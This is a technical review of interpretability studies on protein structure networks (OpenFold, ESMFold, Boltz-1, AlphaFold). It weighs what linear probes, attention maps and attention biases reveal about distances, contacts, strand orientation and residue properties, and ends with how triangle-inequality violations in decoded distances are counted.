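Errors at some distances change during the flat stretch between blocks 18 and 33. Khire and colleagues grouped the pairs by their distance in the final structure and found that, until about block 20, errors fell at every distance for all four probes. Over the next ten blocks, errors rose for pairs 5 to 10 Å apart with every probe, and for pairs under 5 Å apart with three of the four. Errors for pairs 10 to 40 Å apart barely changed, while those for pairs more than 40 Å apart rose slightly with three probes. From block 30 onward, errors fell again at every distance.

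Pairs less than 10 Å apart matter most for contacts, but they are a small minority, so their errors can grow noticeably with little effect on the overall R². Even so, the mean overall R² dipped between blocks 25 and 30 for every probe.

In the same study, Khire and colleagues disabled the feed-forward network that processes the alignment, from a chosen block through to the end of the trunk, and repeated the test with the starting point one block earlier each time. The accuracy of the final structure fell sharply once the disabled stretch reached the middle blocks. OpenFold's accuracy therefore seems to depend on what these middle blocks do to the alignment, even though distances become no easier to read from the pair vectors there. The evidence isn't decisive, because all the later blocks had lost the same component, and the remaining parts of the network may have received inputs unlike any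 in training.

The pair representation could also be changing in ways that these probes cannot detect. Khire and colleagues point out that their probes use only the two vectors for each pair, so they miss anything that the network spreads across other pairs. The middle blocks might also be working on the relative orientation of residues, which distance probes do not measure but which affects the final structure. XGBoost plateaus similarly, which makes it less likely that the distances merely changed into a nonlinear form, but XGBoost can also fail to detect information that is present.

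Similarly, R² may rise because a block makes existing information easier for the probe to read, even if the block computes nothing new about the structure.

### How much comes from sequence position

An R² of 0.50 after a single block looks impressive, but some of it must come from sequence position alone. A rough calculation shows how much this could contribute. In a protein of 100 residues, 36% of pairs are at most 20 places apart. Suppose that these pairs average 12 Å, the others average 19 Å, and the standard deviation of all the distances is 7 Å. Knowing only which group a pair belongs to would give

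R² = 0.36 × 0.64 × (19 − 12)² / 7² ≈ 0.23

A finer division by separation would do better. In a protein of 400 residues, only about 10% of pairs are that close in the sequence, and the same calculation gives 0.09. Sequence position therefore helps most with short proteins, and the average that Khire and colleagues report weights short and long proteins equally.

Liu and colleagues report an R² of only 0.03 for sequence separation alone in their ESMFold data. This probably understates the effect of separation, because they fitted distance as a linear function of |i − j|, whereas distances in a compact protein rise quickly with separation and then level off. ESMFold's starting array has a different learned vector for each separation up to 32, so a linear probe can fit a curved relationship between separation and distance. However, Lu and colleagues describe their probes' accuracy at block 0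 as low in all three networks they studied, which limits how much position can explain in their data.

The 0.50 in OpenFold also reflects more than position. Khire and colleagues saved the vectors after block 0 had run. Before the main trunk, OpenFold, like AlphaFold2, also has a four-block stack for additional aligned sequences, which has its own triangle updates and adds evolutionary information to the pair representation. To find out how much of the 0.50 comes from position, researchers could predict each distance from the average distance at that separation and score the predictions on the same proteins.

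The sequence-gated probe does not remove the effect of position. It receives the range of |i − j|, so it could predict a different average for each range even if it ignored the pair vectors. A better check is to measure accuracy within each range. Khire and colleagues do this with errors in ångströms, and Liu and colleagues break down their R² by separation.

A *control task*, which John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced for language models in 2019, is a more systematic check. They gave each word a random label, the same wherever the word occurred, and trained a probe to predict it. The probe can succeed only by recognising words and memorising their labels, so a high score on the control task casts doubt on its score on the real one. For distance probes, a researcher could assign a random number to each sequence separation and train the same kind of probe to predict it. A good score would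 show that the probe can read the separation from the pair vector and memorise a value for it, and that it might be doing the same when it predicts distances.

Liu and colleagues added features from ESMFold's trunk to a contact probe. As a control, they also added the same features in shuffled order, so that each pair received another pair's features. The shuffled features changed the AUROC by no more than 0.010, which shows that the gain from the real features did not come simply from the extra inputs. But shuffling also breaks the link between the features and sequence separation, so this control cannot show whether the probe relied on separation.

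### Why two ESMFold studies disagree

Lu and colleagues report that R² levels off at about 0.9 in the late blocks of ESMFold, OpenFold and Boltz-1, but Liu and colleagues report an R² of 0.67 for ESMFold's last block.

| | Khire and colleagues | Lu and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks | OpenFold | ESMFold, OpenFold, Boltz-1 | ESMFold |
| Proteins | 552 that OpenFold predicts well | 400 for training and 200 for testing, half helical and half with hairpins | 500 |
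| Numbers per pair | 256 | 128 | 128 |
| Probe | Three linear kinds and XGBoost | Linear | Linear, with a penalty on large weights (ridge regression) |
| R² in the late trunk | 0.93 | About 0.9 | 0.67 |

Both ESMFold studies apply a linear probe to the same 128 numbers, so neither the network nor the input can explain the gap. Recycling probably doesn't explain it either, because Liu and colleagues recorded the pair representation after three recycles, which should make distances easier to read, if anything.

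The choice of proteins is a more likely explanation. The helical proteins that Lu and colleagues chose include coiled coils, in which long helices wind around one another. A single helix of 100 residues is about 150 Å long, whereas a compact protein with the same number of residues is perhaps 35 Å across. Elongated proteins increase the spread of distances, and, as in the 4 Å example, a wider spread can raise 0.67 to 0.91 without any change in the error.

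Poor predictions could also contribute to the lower score. Liu and colleagues mention no filter like the one Khire and colleagues used, so their 500 proteins may include some that ESMFold predicts badly. If they measured distances in experimental structures, those errors would lower the probe's score. The penalty on large weights could lower it further. Running both probes on the same proteins would show how much each difference matters. For now, a score of 0.67 is not good evidence that ESMFold's pair vectors contain less distance information than OpenFold's.

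Liu and colleagues also replaced each pair vector with a code from a sparse autoencoder, which describes the vector using a few entries from a large learned dictionary. This raised R² from 0.67 to 0.69 at the last block and from 0.62 to 0.64 at block 24. The code is calculated from the pair vector and cannot contain extra information, so the linear probe on the original vector must have missed some information, though apparently not much.

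With three recycles, some of the distance information at block 24 may have been present from the start of the last pass. The score of 0.62 at that block therefore may not mean that ESMFold computes most distances in the first half of the trunk.

### Distances and contacts in ESM-2

Liu and colleagues also tried to predict distances from the residue vectors of ESM-2, ESMFold's language model. For each pair, they gave the probe both residue vectors and their entry-by-entry product, [sᵢ; sⱼ; sᵢ ⊙ sⱼ]. On new proteins, R² was −0.11 for the last layer of the 3-billion-parameter model, −0.20 for its layer 24, and −0.00 for the 650-million-parameter model.

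A negative R² is a sign of overfitting, because a probe that ignored its inputs could score close to zero. For the larger model, the probe had 7,680 inputs per pair, compared with 128 for the pair representation. Its 60,000 pairs came from only 500 proteins, so it had fewer than 60,000 independent examples. With so many inputs, a probe can fit peculiarities of the training proteins that do not carry over to new ones.

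The result therefore doesn't show that ESM-2 lacks information about distances. ESMFold predicts a protein's whole structure from only the ESM-2 vectors, the amino-acid types and the residue positions. The information may be spread over many residues, while the probe uses the vectors of only two. The probe also multiplies only matching entries of the two vectors. ESMFold's seq2pair step projects the vectors before multiplying them, so it can combine features that the probe cannot. Contacts can also be read from the attention maps of protein language models, which this probe did not use.

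The same residue vectors contain some readable information about contacts. A linear classifier given the same pairwise inputs from ESM-2's last layer distinguished contacts from other pairs with an AUROC of 0.636, somewhat better than chance. When Liu and colleagues added the sparse code from the trunk, the AUROC rose to 0.954. Unlike R², AUROC depends only on how the classifier ranks the pairs, so a probe can score reasonably well without predicting distances accurately.

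These results support the narrower conclusion that the trunk makes the geometry of each pair much easier to read. They do not show how much of that geometry ESM-2 had already computed in another form.

### Within and between chains in Boltz-1

Boltz-1 predicts complexes, so a pair vector may describe two residues in the same chain or in different chains. *How Do Co-folding Models Organize Structural Information?* (2026) analyses the two cases separately. Linear probes show that most of the information about distances within chains comes from the alignment module, before the Pairformer begins. Information about distances between chains builds up gradually through the Pairformer, in every recycle.

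This is compatible with the low score that Lu and colleagues found at block 0 of Boltz-1. They number the four blocks of the alignment module from 0 to 3 and the Pairformer blocks from 4 to 51, so at block 0 most of the alignment module has not yet run. Their probe proteins were single chains, so their results cover only distances within a chain.

The difference between the two groups probably reflects what an alignment can provide. Correlated mutations within a chain show up in any alignment with enough relatives. Finding them between two chains requires matching each organism's version of one protein with the same organism's version of the other, which is often impossible. AlphaFold3 also depends heavily on its alignments. Jonathan Feldman and Jeffrey Skolnick's *AlphaInterp* (2026) reports that its accuracy collapses without them, although a few sufficiently different relatives restore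 most of it. Using probes, they also find that biophysical features are linearly encoded after the Pairformer.

The gradual build-up between chains is especially relevant to triangle updates, because only these updates can move information between pairs inside Boltz-1's Pairformer. Any new information about the distance between two residues in different chains must therefore have reached their pair vector through them. However, the vector may already have contained the distance in a form that a linear probe could not read, and the Pairformer may only have made it readable. Probe scores alone cannot distinguish these explanations. Repeating the probes with the triangle updates disabled would help, because the distances should still become readable if the feed-forward network is what makes them so.

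## Reading secondary structure, strand orientation and residue properties

Besides distance, probes can read properties from a folding trunk such as whether two strands run in the same direction, whether a residue is buried and what charge it carries. In ESMFold, however, the trunk starts from ESM-2's vectors, so a successful probe may only detect something ESM-2 had already computed. Liu and colleagues therefore measured how much the trunk adds.

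### What the trunk adds to ESM-2

For each property, they trained one linear classifier on the vectors from ESM-2's last layer and another on the same vectors joined to the sparse code from ESMFold's trunk. They then compared the two classifiers' AUROC scores on new proteins. They sampled 70 residues per protein for single-residue properties and 220 pairs per protein for relations. For relations, the ESM-2 classifier used the same pairwise inputs as their distance probe.

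| Property | Concerns | ESM-2 alone | With trunk code | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact | Two residues | 0.636 | 0.954 | +0.318 |
| Ladder continuation | Two residues | 0.644 | 0.853 | +0.209 |
| Parallel or antiparallel strands | Two residues | 0.873 | 0.959 | +0.086 |
| Metal binding | One residue | 0.978 | 0.992 | +0.014 |
| Strand | One residue | 0.961 | 0.969 | +0.008 |
| Active site | One residue | 0.978 | 0.984 | +0.006 |
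| Ligand binding | One residue | 0.923 | 0.924 | +0.001 |
| Burial | One residue | 0.827 | 0.827 | −0.000 |

(A ladder is an unbroken run of paired residues across two neighbouring strands. A buried residue is one that the rest of the protein shields from water.)

The gains for the three relations are far above the 0.010 range of the shuffled control, the gain for metal binding is slightly above it, and the others are indistinguishable from zero.

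A ceiling effect explains part of this pattern. ESM-2 alone scored 0.978 for metal binding, so the trunk could add at most 0.022. It added 64% of that possible gain, about the same share as for strand orientation (68%). Some of these properties are also easy to predict from residue type, which alone gave an AUROC of about 0.90 for active sites and 0.89 for metal binding in a separate analysis by Liu and colleagues. Burial is better evidence that the trunk adds little about single residues, because ESM-2 left plenty of room for improvement and the trunk code still added nothing.

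Even that doesn't prove that the trunk holds no new information about burial. The sparse code describes each vector with only 16 active entries and reproduces 86 to 90% of the variance in the single representation, so this test can't detect anything in the remainder. Conversely, the large gains for contacts and ladders may partly reflect the limits of the ESM-2 probe, as with distance.

Liu and colleagues also pooled each code over whole proteins and used the pooled vectors to find proteins with the same enzyme class or fold. Whether ESM-2 or the trunk did better depended on the pooling method, and they draw no conclusion from the comparison.

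### Parallel and antiparallel strands

Strand orientation is the cleanest of the three relations because distance cannot give the answer away. Liu and colleagues compared only residues that were already paired across two strands, and only within a common range of distances. The parallel and antiparallel pairs differed by just 0.05 Å in mean distance, and distance alone scored 0.511, which is close to chance. The pair code alone scored 0.965, compared with 0.862 for ESM-2. (These figures differ slightly from those in the table, where the probe on the trunk code also receives ESM-2's vectors.)

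The pair code must therefore contain information about the two residues' surroundings. Take two straight strands 5 Å apart, with residue i opposite residue j and each strand advancing 3.3 Å per residue. Residues i+2 and j+2 are also 5 Å apart if the strands are parallel, but √(5² + 13.2²) ≈ 14.1 Å apart if they are antiparallel.

A single triangle update could not determine strand orientation from the distances within the ladder. When it updates (i, j), it uses only pairs that include i or j, and residue i is 8.3 Å from both j+2 and j−2 whichever way the other strand runs. Two updates would be enough, which is easily within the trunk's capacity. The first could carry information from (i+2, j+2) to (i, j+2), and the second could carry it on to (i, j). But the probe result doesn't show that the information took this route, because seq2pair can also add details about the two residues' surroundings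 to their pair vector.

Matching the distances doesn't remove every shortcut either, because a probe could still use sequence separation. The strands of a hairpin are antiparallel and close together in the sequence, while two neighbouring parallel strands need a longer connection because the chain has to return to the same end before the second strand starts. Suppose that 40% of antiparallel pairs are closer in sequence than any parallel pair, and that separation is uninformative for the rest. Sequence separation alone would then score 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.70. ESMFold's pair vectors contain sequence separation from the start, and Liu and colleagues don't mention matching on it.

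A probe can also use the type of fold to predict strand orientation. In proteins that alternate between helices and strands, the strands are mostly parallel, so a probe that detects this pattern can predict the orientation of most strand pairs. This may be why ESM-2 does so well. Comparing pairs with the same sequence separation within the same protein would remove both shortcuts.

### Residue frames and angles

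The labels "parallel" and "antiparallel" describe orientation very coarsely. A full description gives each residue a *frame*, three perpendicular axes fixed to its backbone. If the matrices Rᵢ and Rⱼ hold the axes of residues i and j, the rotation from one to the other is RᵢᵀRⱼ, which takes three angles to specify.

There appears to be no published probe of such rotations, or of backbone angles, in AlphaFold2's activations. Khire and colleagues decode only Cα distances from OpenFold. AlphaFold2 handles frames explicitly only in the structure module, which also predicts the backbone's torsion angles from them, as *A Model-Centric Review of Deep Learning for Protein Design* (2025) describes. This module starts with every residue in the same orientation, so it has to derive the final orientations from the single and pair representations. A probe for RᵢᵀRⱼ could show how well the trunk's representations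 already encode these orientations.

The strand result is only weak evidence on this point. It covers paired strands but leaves out the angle at which two helices cross, the twist between neighbouring strands, and which side of the sheet a side chain points from. It also doesn't test handedness, because parallel strands are still parallel in a mirror image. The usual helix and strand labels are also unchanged in a mirror image, because the program DSSP assigns them from hydrogen bonds. A trunk could therefore give perfect distances, strand orientations and secondary structure without representing handedness.

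### Functional sites and burial at different depths

Liu and colleagues also tracked two properties of single residues from the last layer of ESM-2 to the end of the trunk. Catalytic sites, where an enzyme's reaction takes place, were easiest to detect in ESM-2 and became harder to detect with depth, while burial became easier. They conclude that the trunk gets information about function from the language model and computes burial itself.

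The conclusion about burial fits poorly with the incremental test, in which the trunk code added nothing to ESM-2's score for burial. Both results can be right if the trunk makes burial easier to read without adding information that ESM-2 lacked. In that case, the rise with depth is not evidence that the trunk computes burial.

Residue type also complicates the detection of functional sites, because a detector for one kind of site may only be detecting the amino acid that usually occurs there. Liu and colleagues controlled for this by comparing each residue only with residues of the same type in the same protein. The score of their best detector for glycosylation, the attachment of sugars, fell from 0.950 to 0.563, so it was mostly detecting asparagine. When they used the same-type comparison to choose the detector as well, the score rose to 0.782. Scores for catalytic sites and burial stayed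 at 0.87 and 0.95 under the control.

Simple geometry also explains part of the signal for catalytic sites, which tend to lie near the middle of a protein. Without the same-type restriction, a score based only on distance from the centre reached an AUROC of 0.82.

### Charge

Charge follows from residue type, which all of these networks receive as input, so the single representation contains it, as expected. Lu and colleagues used charge to find out when chemical information reaches the pair representation.

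They first averaged the single-representation vectors of positively charged residues, counting histidine as positive, and subtracted the average for negatively charged residues. A residue's position along the resulting direction indicates its charge. In ESMFold and OpenFold, this position separated positive from negative residues with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.9 at block 0 and nearly 1 within the first ten blocks. In Boltz-1, the AUROC rose from about 0.75 to 0.95 during the alignment module.

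They then trained linear classifiers to predict the charge of residue i from the pair vector zᵢⱼ, using pairs of residues at least four positions apart. Accuracy was near chance at block 0 in all three networks. It rose over blocks 0 to 15 in ESMFold and OpenFold, while in Boltz-1 it rose only over the alignment module. The rises match where each network runs seq2pair or its equivalent, which is good evidence that charge reaches the pair vectors by that route.

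Accounts conflict on how OpenFold's and Boltz-1's pair vectors begin. If they began as sᵢ + sⱼ plus position, as Ouyang-Zhang and colleagues write, a linear classifier should already predict charge better than chance at the start. Its accuracy there is close to chance, which favours the view that position dominates the initial vectors.

In blocks 35 to 47, charge became somewhat harder to read from the pair vectors. Lu and colleagues suggest that the trunk is converting chemical features into geometric ones. This is plausible because distances are highly readable by then, but the network could also be storing charge in a form that a linear classifier misses.

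### Secondary structure in AlphaFold3-style networks

Jedryszek and colleagues probed Boltz-1's single representation for secondary structure, but did not probe the pair representation. Their linear classifiers for helix, strand and coil (everything else) reached F1 scores of 0.79 to 0.90 across the depth of the Pairformer. evolve-away's *Model Card for Boltz-1 SAEs* lists the same range under the title *Where a folding model keeps biology*, which seems to be an earlier title of the preprint.

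At the end of the trunk, the F1 scores were 0.90 for coil, 0.85 for helix and 0.82 for strand. This ranking is misleading because the three states are not equally common. In the proteins with labels from AlphaFold structures, coil makes up 51% of residues, so labeling every residue coil would score 0.68. Strand makes up only 12%, so labeling every residue strand would score 0.21. The measure is also lenient, because it counts a whole helix as found if the classifier correctly labels a single residue in it.

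The classifiers identified amino-acid type almost perfectly, with an F1 of 0.996. They scored 0.86 for disordered regions and 0.76 for signal peptides, short segments that direct a protein to its destination. They scored only 0.43 for disulfide bonds, which link two cysteines, but the labels for these bonds look unsuitable because they apparently cover the whole stretch of chain between the two cysteines. The labels mark 1,179 residues in 25 continuous runs, about 47 residues per run.

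Missing labels probably also lower some of these scores. The labels for signal peptides and disulfide bonds come from SwissProt, a curated database that leaves most residues unlabelled. When Jedryszek and colleagues scored helices against SwissProt instead of DSSP, F1 fell from 0.85 to 0.41, and 90% of the apparent false positives were helices.

*AlphaInterp* reports much weaker results for AlphaFold3. Linear probes on the single representation predicted secondary structure with an accuracy of 0.43 before the Pairformer and 0.57 after its last pass. Scores for burial depth rose from 0.05 to 0.15, and those for solvent exposure from 0.02 to 0.09. The two networks have similar trunks, so the gap in secondary structure probably comes more from the probes and scoring than from what the networks represent. AlphaFold3's starting accuracy may be lower partly because Jedryszek and colleagues recorded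 Boltz-1 after it had already recycled once.

### The proposed division of labour

Liu and colleagues propose that ESMFold's single representation carries the language model's information about residues, while the pair representation computes geometry. The incremental test supports this, because the trunk produces large gains only for relations between residues.

Their other main support comes from labels that a language model gave to each entry in the sparse dictionaries. They sorted these labels into sequence and geometry, leaving out ambiguous categories such as secondary structure. Geometry accounted for 91% of the labels for the pair representation and 57% for the single representation. In the single representation, geometry's share fell from 75% at block 0 to 43% at the last block.

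The wording of the question doesn't seem to explain the difference. When Liu and colleagues swapped the questions for the two representations, the geometric share was 99% for pairs and 32% for single residues. But they didn't change the evidence given to the language model. For a pair feature, that evidence begins with the typical distance, sequence separation, burial and secondary structure of the pairs that activate it, which encourages a geometric name whichever question is used.

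In AlphaFold3-style networks, *AlphaInterp* found that the single and pair representations share much of their information about secondary structure, burial and solvent exposure, but that the pair representation has more predictive power of its own. This supports a special role for the pair representation in geometry, but it also means that the single representation is not the main source of information about some properties of single residues.

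*How Do Co-folding Models Organize Structural Information?* gives a different account of Boltz-1, in which the single and pair representations both hold geometry, but at different scales. In this account, the single representation carries the atomic detail inside each token, which for a protein is one residue. Pair vectors within a chain carry the shape of that chain, and those between chains control how the molecules are positioned relative to one another.

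The distinction between inherited and computed information is also harder to apply to Boltz-1, because for a single chain its Pairformer inherits much of the geometry from the alignment module.

Charge can be read from pair vectors in all three networks that Lu and colleagues studied, and secondary structure can be read from Boltz-1's single representation, so the two representations do not strictly separate residue properties from relations between residues. The evidence better supports a weaker claim, that relations between residues are easier to read from the pair representation. This is partly due to the format, because only the pair representation has a separate vector for each pair of residues. Applying the incremental test to Boltz-1, by adding its pair vectors to a probe on the single representation and then doing the reverse, would measure how much information each representation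 contains that the other lacks.

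## Attention maps and attention biases

An *attention map* is the table of weights that one attention head computes each time the network runs. Unlike a probe, it requires no training by the researcher. Each row of the map belongs to one query and sums to 1, and each entry is the share of information that the query takes from one key. If the large entries fall on pairs of residues in contact, the head is moving information between residues that are close in space.

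### What one map covers

In ESMFold's trunk and Boltz-1's Pairformer, attention between residues produces one residue-by-residue map per head. Attention over alignments and triangle attention produce many more. *DeepSpeed4Science Initiative* (2023), which describes faster code for these operations, gives the array shapes for attention within an alignment. Row-wise attention produces a separate residue-by-residue map for every aligned sequence. Column-wise attention compares the sequences at a single position, so its maps are sequence-by-sequence.

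Triangle attention has one map per residue because, as *TurboPairFormer* (2026) describes, the starting-node version runs separately on each row of the pair representation.

| Attention | Sides of one map | Maps per head for 100 residues | Bias from the pair vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between residues | Residues | 1 | Yes |
| Alignment, row-wise | Residues | One per aligned sequence | Yes, the same for every sequence |
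| Alignment, column-wise | Aligned sequences | 100 | No |
| Triangle, starting node | Pairs that start at one residue | 100 | Yes, the same for every starting residue |

In the starting-node triangle map for residue 18, the entry in row 40 and column 75 is the attention weight from the pair (18, 40) to the pair (18, 75), though it is easy to misread as attention from residue 18 to another residue. The bias for this entry comes from the pair (40, 75), so it is the same in all 100 maps. The maps differ only because of their queries and keys.

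The number of maps is also a problem. AlphaFold2 has 48 blocks, each with two versions of triangle attention, and each version has four heads. Each head produces one map per residue, so one pass over a protein of 100 residues produces 38,400 maps. A few striking examples chosen from so many are weak evidence about the whole network.

### Contacts in the attention of language models

Researchers first found residue contacts in the attention maps of protein language models, which are trained on sequences alone. In 2021 Jesse Vig and colleagues compared the maps of five such models with known structures. In each model's best head, roughly 45 to 63% of the attention weights above 0.3 fell on residue pairs in contact, while only 1.3% of all residue pairs were in contact.

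In the same year, Roshan Rao and colleagues used logistic regression to combine the attention maps from all the heads of a protein language model. They needed only 20 proteins with known structures to fit the regression, which predicted contacts about as well as Gremlin, an established method that requires an alignment. Twenty proteins are far too few to learn how proteins fold, so the language model must already have computed most of the contact information.

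*Predicting RNA Structure Utilizing Attention from Pretrained Language Models* (2025) repeats the head-by-head comparison on 15,008 proteins. For the version of ESM-2 that ESMFold uses, up to 95.8% of the attention weights above 0.3 in the top heads fell on contacts. That figure is for the best of 1,440 heads (36 layers with 40 heads each), and a head with very few weights above 0.3 could reach a high percentage if those few fell on contacts.

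These results help explain why a linear classifier found contacts so poorly in the residue vectors of ESM-2's last layer. ESM-2 computes many contacts, but they are easier to find in its attention maps than in pairs of residue vectors. ESMFold's trunk doesn't normally receive these maps, so it has to recover the contacts from the residue vectors.

### Examples from AlphaFold2

Jumper and colleagues interpret some of AlphaFold2's attention maps in their supplement. The examples are a small selection from relatively short proteins with shallow alignments, which are easier to draw. *Inside AlphaFold2*, an online explainer, describes three of the patterns:

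- Some triangle attention has a radius of about four residues, the spacing of hydrogen bonds in an alpha helix.
- Some triangle attention links cysteines, as disulfide bonds do.
- Column-wise attention in the alignment concentrates more and more on the first row, the protein's own sequence, as recycling proceeds.

The first two patterns have simpler explanations than a representation of the structure. A head could use sequence separation to favour residues up to four places away, whether or not they are in a helix, and could find cysteines from their residue type. A protein with six cysteines has 15 possible pairs but at most three disulfide bonds at a time, so comparing attention on bonded and unbonded pairs would test whether the head uses more than residue type. The equivalent test for the helix pattern is whether it weakens in strands.

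The shift towards the first row makes sense because AlphaFold2 takes the single representation from that row. Anything useful in the other sequences has to reach that row or the pair representation before the structure module runs.

### Contacts in the pair2seq bias

Lu and colleagues looked instead at the bias that pair2seq adds to attention between residues. The bias is better evidence about the pair representation than a map of the final attention weights, which also depend on queries and keys. A large weight between two residues in contact may come entirely from their queries and keys. The bias is w · zᵢⱼ, a linear function of one pair vector, so if it separates contacts from other pairs, the pair vector must contain information about contacts.

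Each head's w is in effect a linear probe that the network learned during its own training. Nobody fitted it to contact labels afterwards, so its success can't be due to overfitting by the researcher. Unlike an ordinary probe, it also shows that a later calculation takes this information as an input. AlphaFold3's alignment module relies even more on such biases, because it computes its attention weights from the pair vectors alone, without queries or keys.

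For every block, Lu and colleagues extracted the bias for all residue pairs and measured how well its size distinguished pairs closer than 8 Å from more distant pairs. The bias separated the two groups cleanly in the middle and late blocks of ESMFold, OpenFold and Boltz-1. The AUROC approached 1.0 in the late blocks of ESMFold and reached about 0.9 over a similar range of blocks in the other two networks.

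They also plotted the bias, averaged over heads, for a protein made mostly of antiparallel strands. At block 32 of ESMFold, positive values concentrated on the contacts, including those between strands, well away from the diagonal. Some individual heads matched the contacts closely, while others were more diffuse or seemed to reflect other spatial relationships. The same was true of a second protein, a beta helix.

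Because contacts are rare, most pairs with a high bias can be non-contacts even when the AUROC is 0.9. Suppose that 5% of pairs are in contact, and that the bias is normally distributed with the same variance for contacts and non-contacts. At a threshold that catches half of the contacts, about 57% of the pairs above it would be non-contacts. Many of these could be near misses, such as pairs 9 Å apart, which would still be useful to the network.

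Sequence position also contributes to the score. Residues one or two places apart are always within 8 Å of each other, as are residues up to four places apart in a helix. If 60% of contacts but no non-contacts were within four places, and separation did not distinguish the remaining contacts from non-contacts, separation alone would score 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.80. Contact prediction studies usually exclude pairs less than six places apart for this reason, but Lu and colleagues describe their score as covering all pairs.

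Sequence position probably doesn't explain the whole result. It is available from block 0, yet the bias separates contacts cleanly only from the middle of the trunk onward. The bias between distant strands also can't come from sequence separation alone. Repeating the measurement on pairs at least 24 residues apart would show how much of the 0.9 in OpenFold and Boltz-1 remains.

### From the bias to the attention weights

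Lu and colleagues conclude that late attention between residues preferentially follows the contacts in the pair representation. The AUROC doesn't quite establish this, because it doesn't depend on how large the biases are. If every contact had a bias of 0.001 and every other pair had 0, the AUROC would be perfect, but the effect on attention would be negligible.

Suppose a residue attends to 100 residues, five of them in contact with it, and the query-key scores are all equal. Without a bias, the five contacts receive 5% of the attention. A bias of 2 multiplies each contact's weight relative to the others by e², or about 7.4, and raises their share to 28%. A bias of 4 raises it to 74%. If the query-key scores for the other 95 residues were higher by the same amount as the bias, the effect would cancel.

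Lu and colleagues measured the size of the pair2seq contribution and found that it is small in the early blocks and rises sharply in the late ones, which makes a negligible effect less likely. However, they scaled each pathway relative to its own size across the trunk, so the result doesn't show how large the bias is compared with the query and key scores. Comparing the final attention weights with and without the bias would settle whether its effect is negligible.

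Lu and colleagues did not make the same measurement for triangle attention, but it would be useful there. If the bias from the third edge did not separate near pairs from distant ones, triangle attention could not estimate distances in the way illustrated earlier.

### Tools for extracting maps

Several tools now export these maps. vizfold's *attention-viz-demo* runs OpenFold, saves the largest attention scores from each layer and head, and draws them as arcs along the sequence or as lines on the predicted structure, with thicker lines for larger weights. It covers row-wise alignment attention and starting-node triangle attention. Its examples come from the last Evoformer block for a single protein, 6KWC.

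Keeping only the largest scores saves a lot of space. At four bytes per weight, the triangle maps for a protein of 100 residues take about 1.5 gigabytes, and those for 400 residues take 64 times as much. But keeping so few scores can also make plots misleading. A map for 100 residues has 10,000 weights, so the top 50 are only 0.5% of them, and a plot of 50 lines can suggest a clear pattern even if the full map is almost uniform.

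*A Composable and Modular Framework for Protein Structure Prediction on HPC* (Vennamreddy, Virani and colleagues, 2026) extends the project to ESMFold and Boltz-2, the successor to Boltz-1. Its ESMFold maps come from all 36 layers of ESM-2 and from the structure module, but not from the folding trunk between them.

For Boltz-2, the tool tries to capture the real triangle-attention weights, which only some versions expose. Otherwise, it takes the length of each vector in the attention output and rescales the lengths to run from 0 to 1. Vennamreddy and colleagues state that this substitute, which their published example uses, is not an attention distribution. The tool can also copy the substitute map into four head slots to suit the plotting software, so four similar-looking panels may contain the same data.

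In that example, the strongest values are spread out in the early Pairformer blocks and concentrate on fewer residue pairs in the later ones. Vennamreddy and colleagues consider this consistent with gradual refinement of the geometry. This is weak evidence because the run had no alignment and the plots show only the 50 largest values. Vector lengths can also become more uneven with depth for reasons unrelated to geometry.

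### Attention and the predicted structure

A large attention weight can have little effect on the output, because the value vector it multiplies may be close to zero. AlphaFold2 also multiplies the result by a gate, so a weight of 0.9 with a gate value of 0.01 contributes almost nothing. The 2023 review *Transformer-based deep learning for predicting protein properties in the life sciences* also warns that attention analysis does not necessarily identify the important features.

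*Conformational Attention Analysis Tool* (CAAT) connects attention with predictions more systematically. *Explaining how mutations affect AlphaFold predictions* introduces it as a way to find the amino acids that determine which conformation AlphaFold predicts. Its documentation, *running caat*, describes options for exporting individual AlphaFold2 attention heads and comparing two related proteins. For example, in XCL1, a protein that switches between two folds, the attention heads showed a network of residues specific to one fold.

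The study then found that modifying the amino acids CAAT identified changed AlphaFold's predictions substantially, while modifying the others had less effect. The attention patterns are therefore useful for predicting which mutations will affect AlphaFold's predictions. This doesn't show that the attention itself produces the effect, because a mutation changes the input to every part of the network.

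Proteins that switch folds may also be unusual. *Looking inside AlphaFold's black box* (Clore, Thole and colleagues, 2026) reports that a linear classifier can sometimes reproduce AlphaFold's choice between the two folds of such a protein. A choice this simple could depend on a few residues even if most predictions do not. One reader of the CAAT preprint asked whether the sparse patterns it describes are specific to fold-switching proteins or occur throughout AlphaFold.

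A more direct test is to disable the attention pathway, pair2seq. Lu and colleagues made helical regions fold as hairpins by inserting a hairpin's residue vectors at block 0, then disabled pair2seq for 15 blocks at a time. This had little effect on hairpin formation in any of the three networks, whichever blocks they chose. The contact information in the bias therefore seems unnecessary for forming these hairpins, at least in any one stretch of 15 blocks. It could still matter for larger structures, since each hairpin was only 15 to 20 residues long.

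Removal experiments also limit what triangle-attention maps can explain. Ouyang-Zhang and colleagues trained a network without triangle attention that predicts protein structures about as well as one that has it. *Quantifying the Role of OpenFold Components in Protein Structure Prediction* (2025) reports that skipping triangle attention in trained OpenFold has minimal impact on most proteins, and that skipping row-wise alignment attention has only a minor impact. These are the two kinds of attention that the OpenFold visualisation tool displays.

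## Counting triangle-inequality violations in decoded distances

With a trained probe for every block, researchers can decode all of a protein's pairwise distances at each depth of the trunk and check whether they satisfy the triangle inequality. Khire and colleagues did this for OpenFold, using the same 552 proteins and four probes as in their distance measurements. They knew of no earlier such test on a folding network's pair vectors.

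### Measuring a violation

The count covers every set of three residues once, which makes 161,700 triangles for a protein of 100 residues and about 10.6 million for one of 400. For each triangle, Khire and colleagues sort the decoded sides from shortest to longest, â ≤ b̂ ≤ ĉ, and compute the excess:

δ = max(ĉ − â − b̂, 0)

Decoded sides of 4, 5 and 12 Å give an excess of 3 Å. (Linear probes sometimes predict negative distances, which the researchers first set to zero.)

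They summarise the excesses in two ways. The *violation fraction* is the share of triangles with an excess above zero, so an excess of 0.01 Å counts as much as one of 3 Å. The *normalised mean violation*, their main measure, takes size into account. It divides each excess by

r = √((a² + b² + c²) / 3)

where a, b and c are the sides of the same triangle in OpenFold's final predicted structure, and then averages over all triangles, including those without a violation. If the final sides in the example are 4, 5 and 8 Å, r is 5.92 Å and the triangle's value is 3 / 5.92 ≈ 0.51. A protein in which one triangle in 100 had this value and the rest had none would score 0.005.

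Taking r from the final structure keeps the denominator the same for every block and probe. If r came from the decoded sides instead, it would be 7.85 Å and the value would drop to 0.38. This would understate the error, because the overlong side would also increase the denominator.

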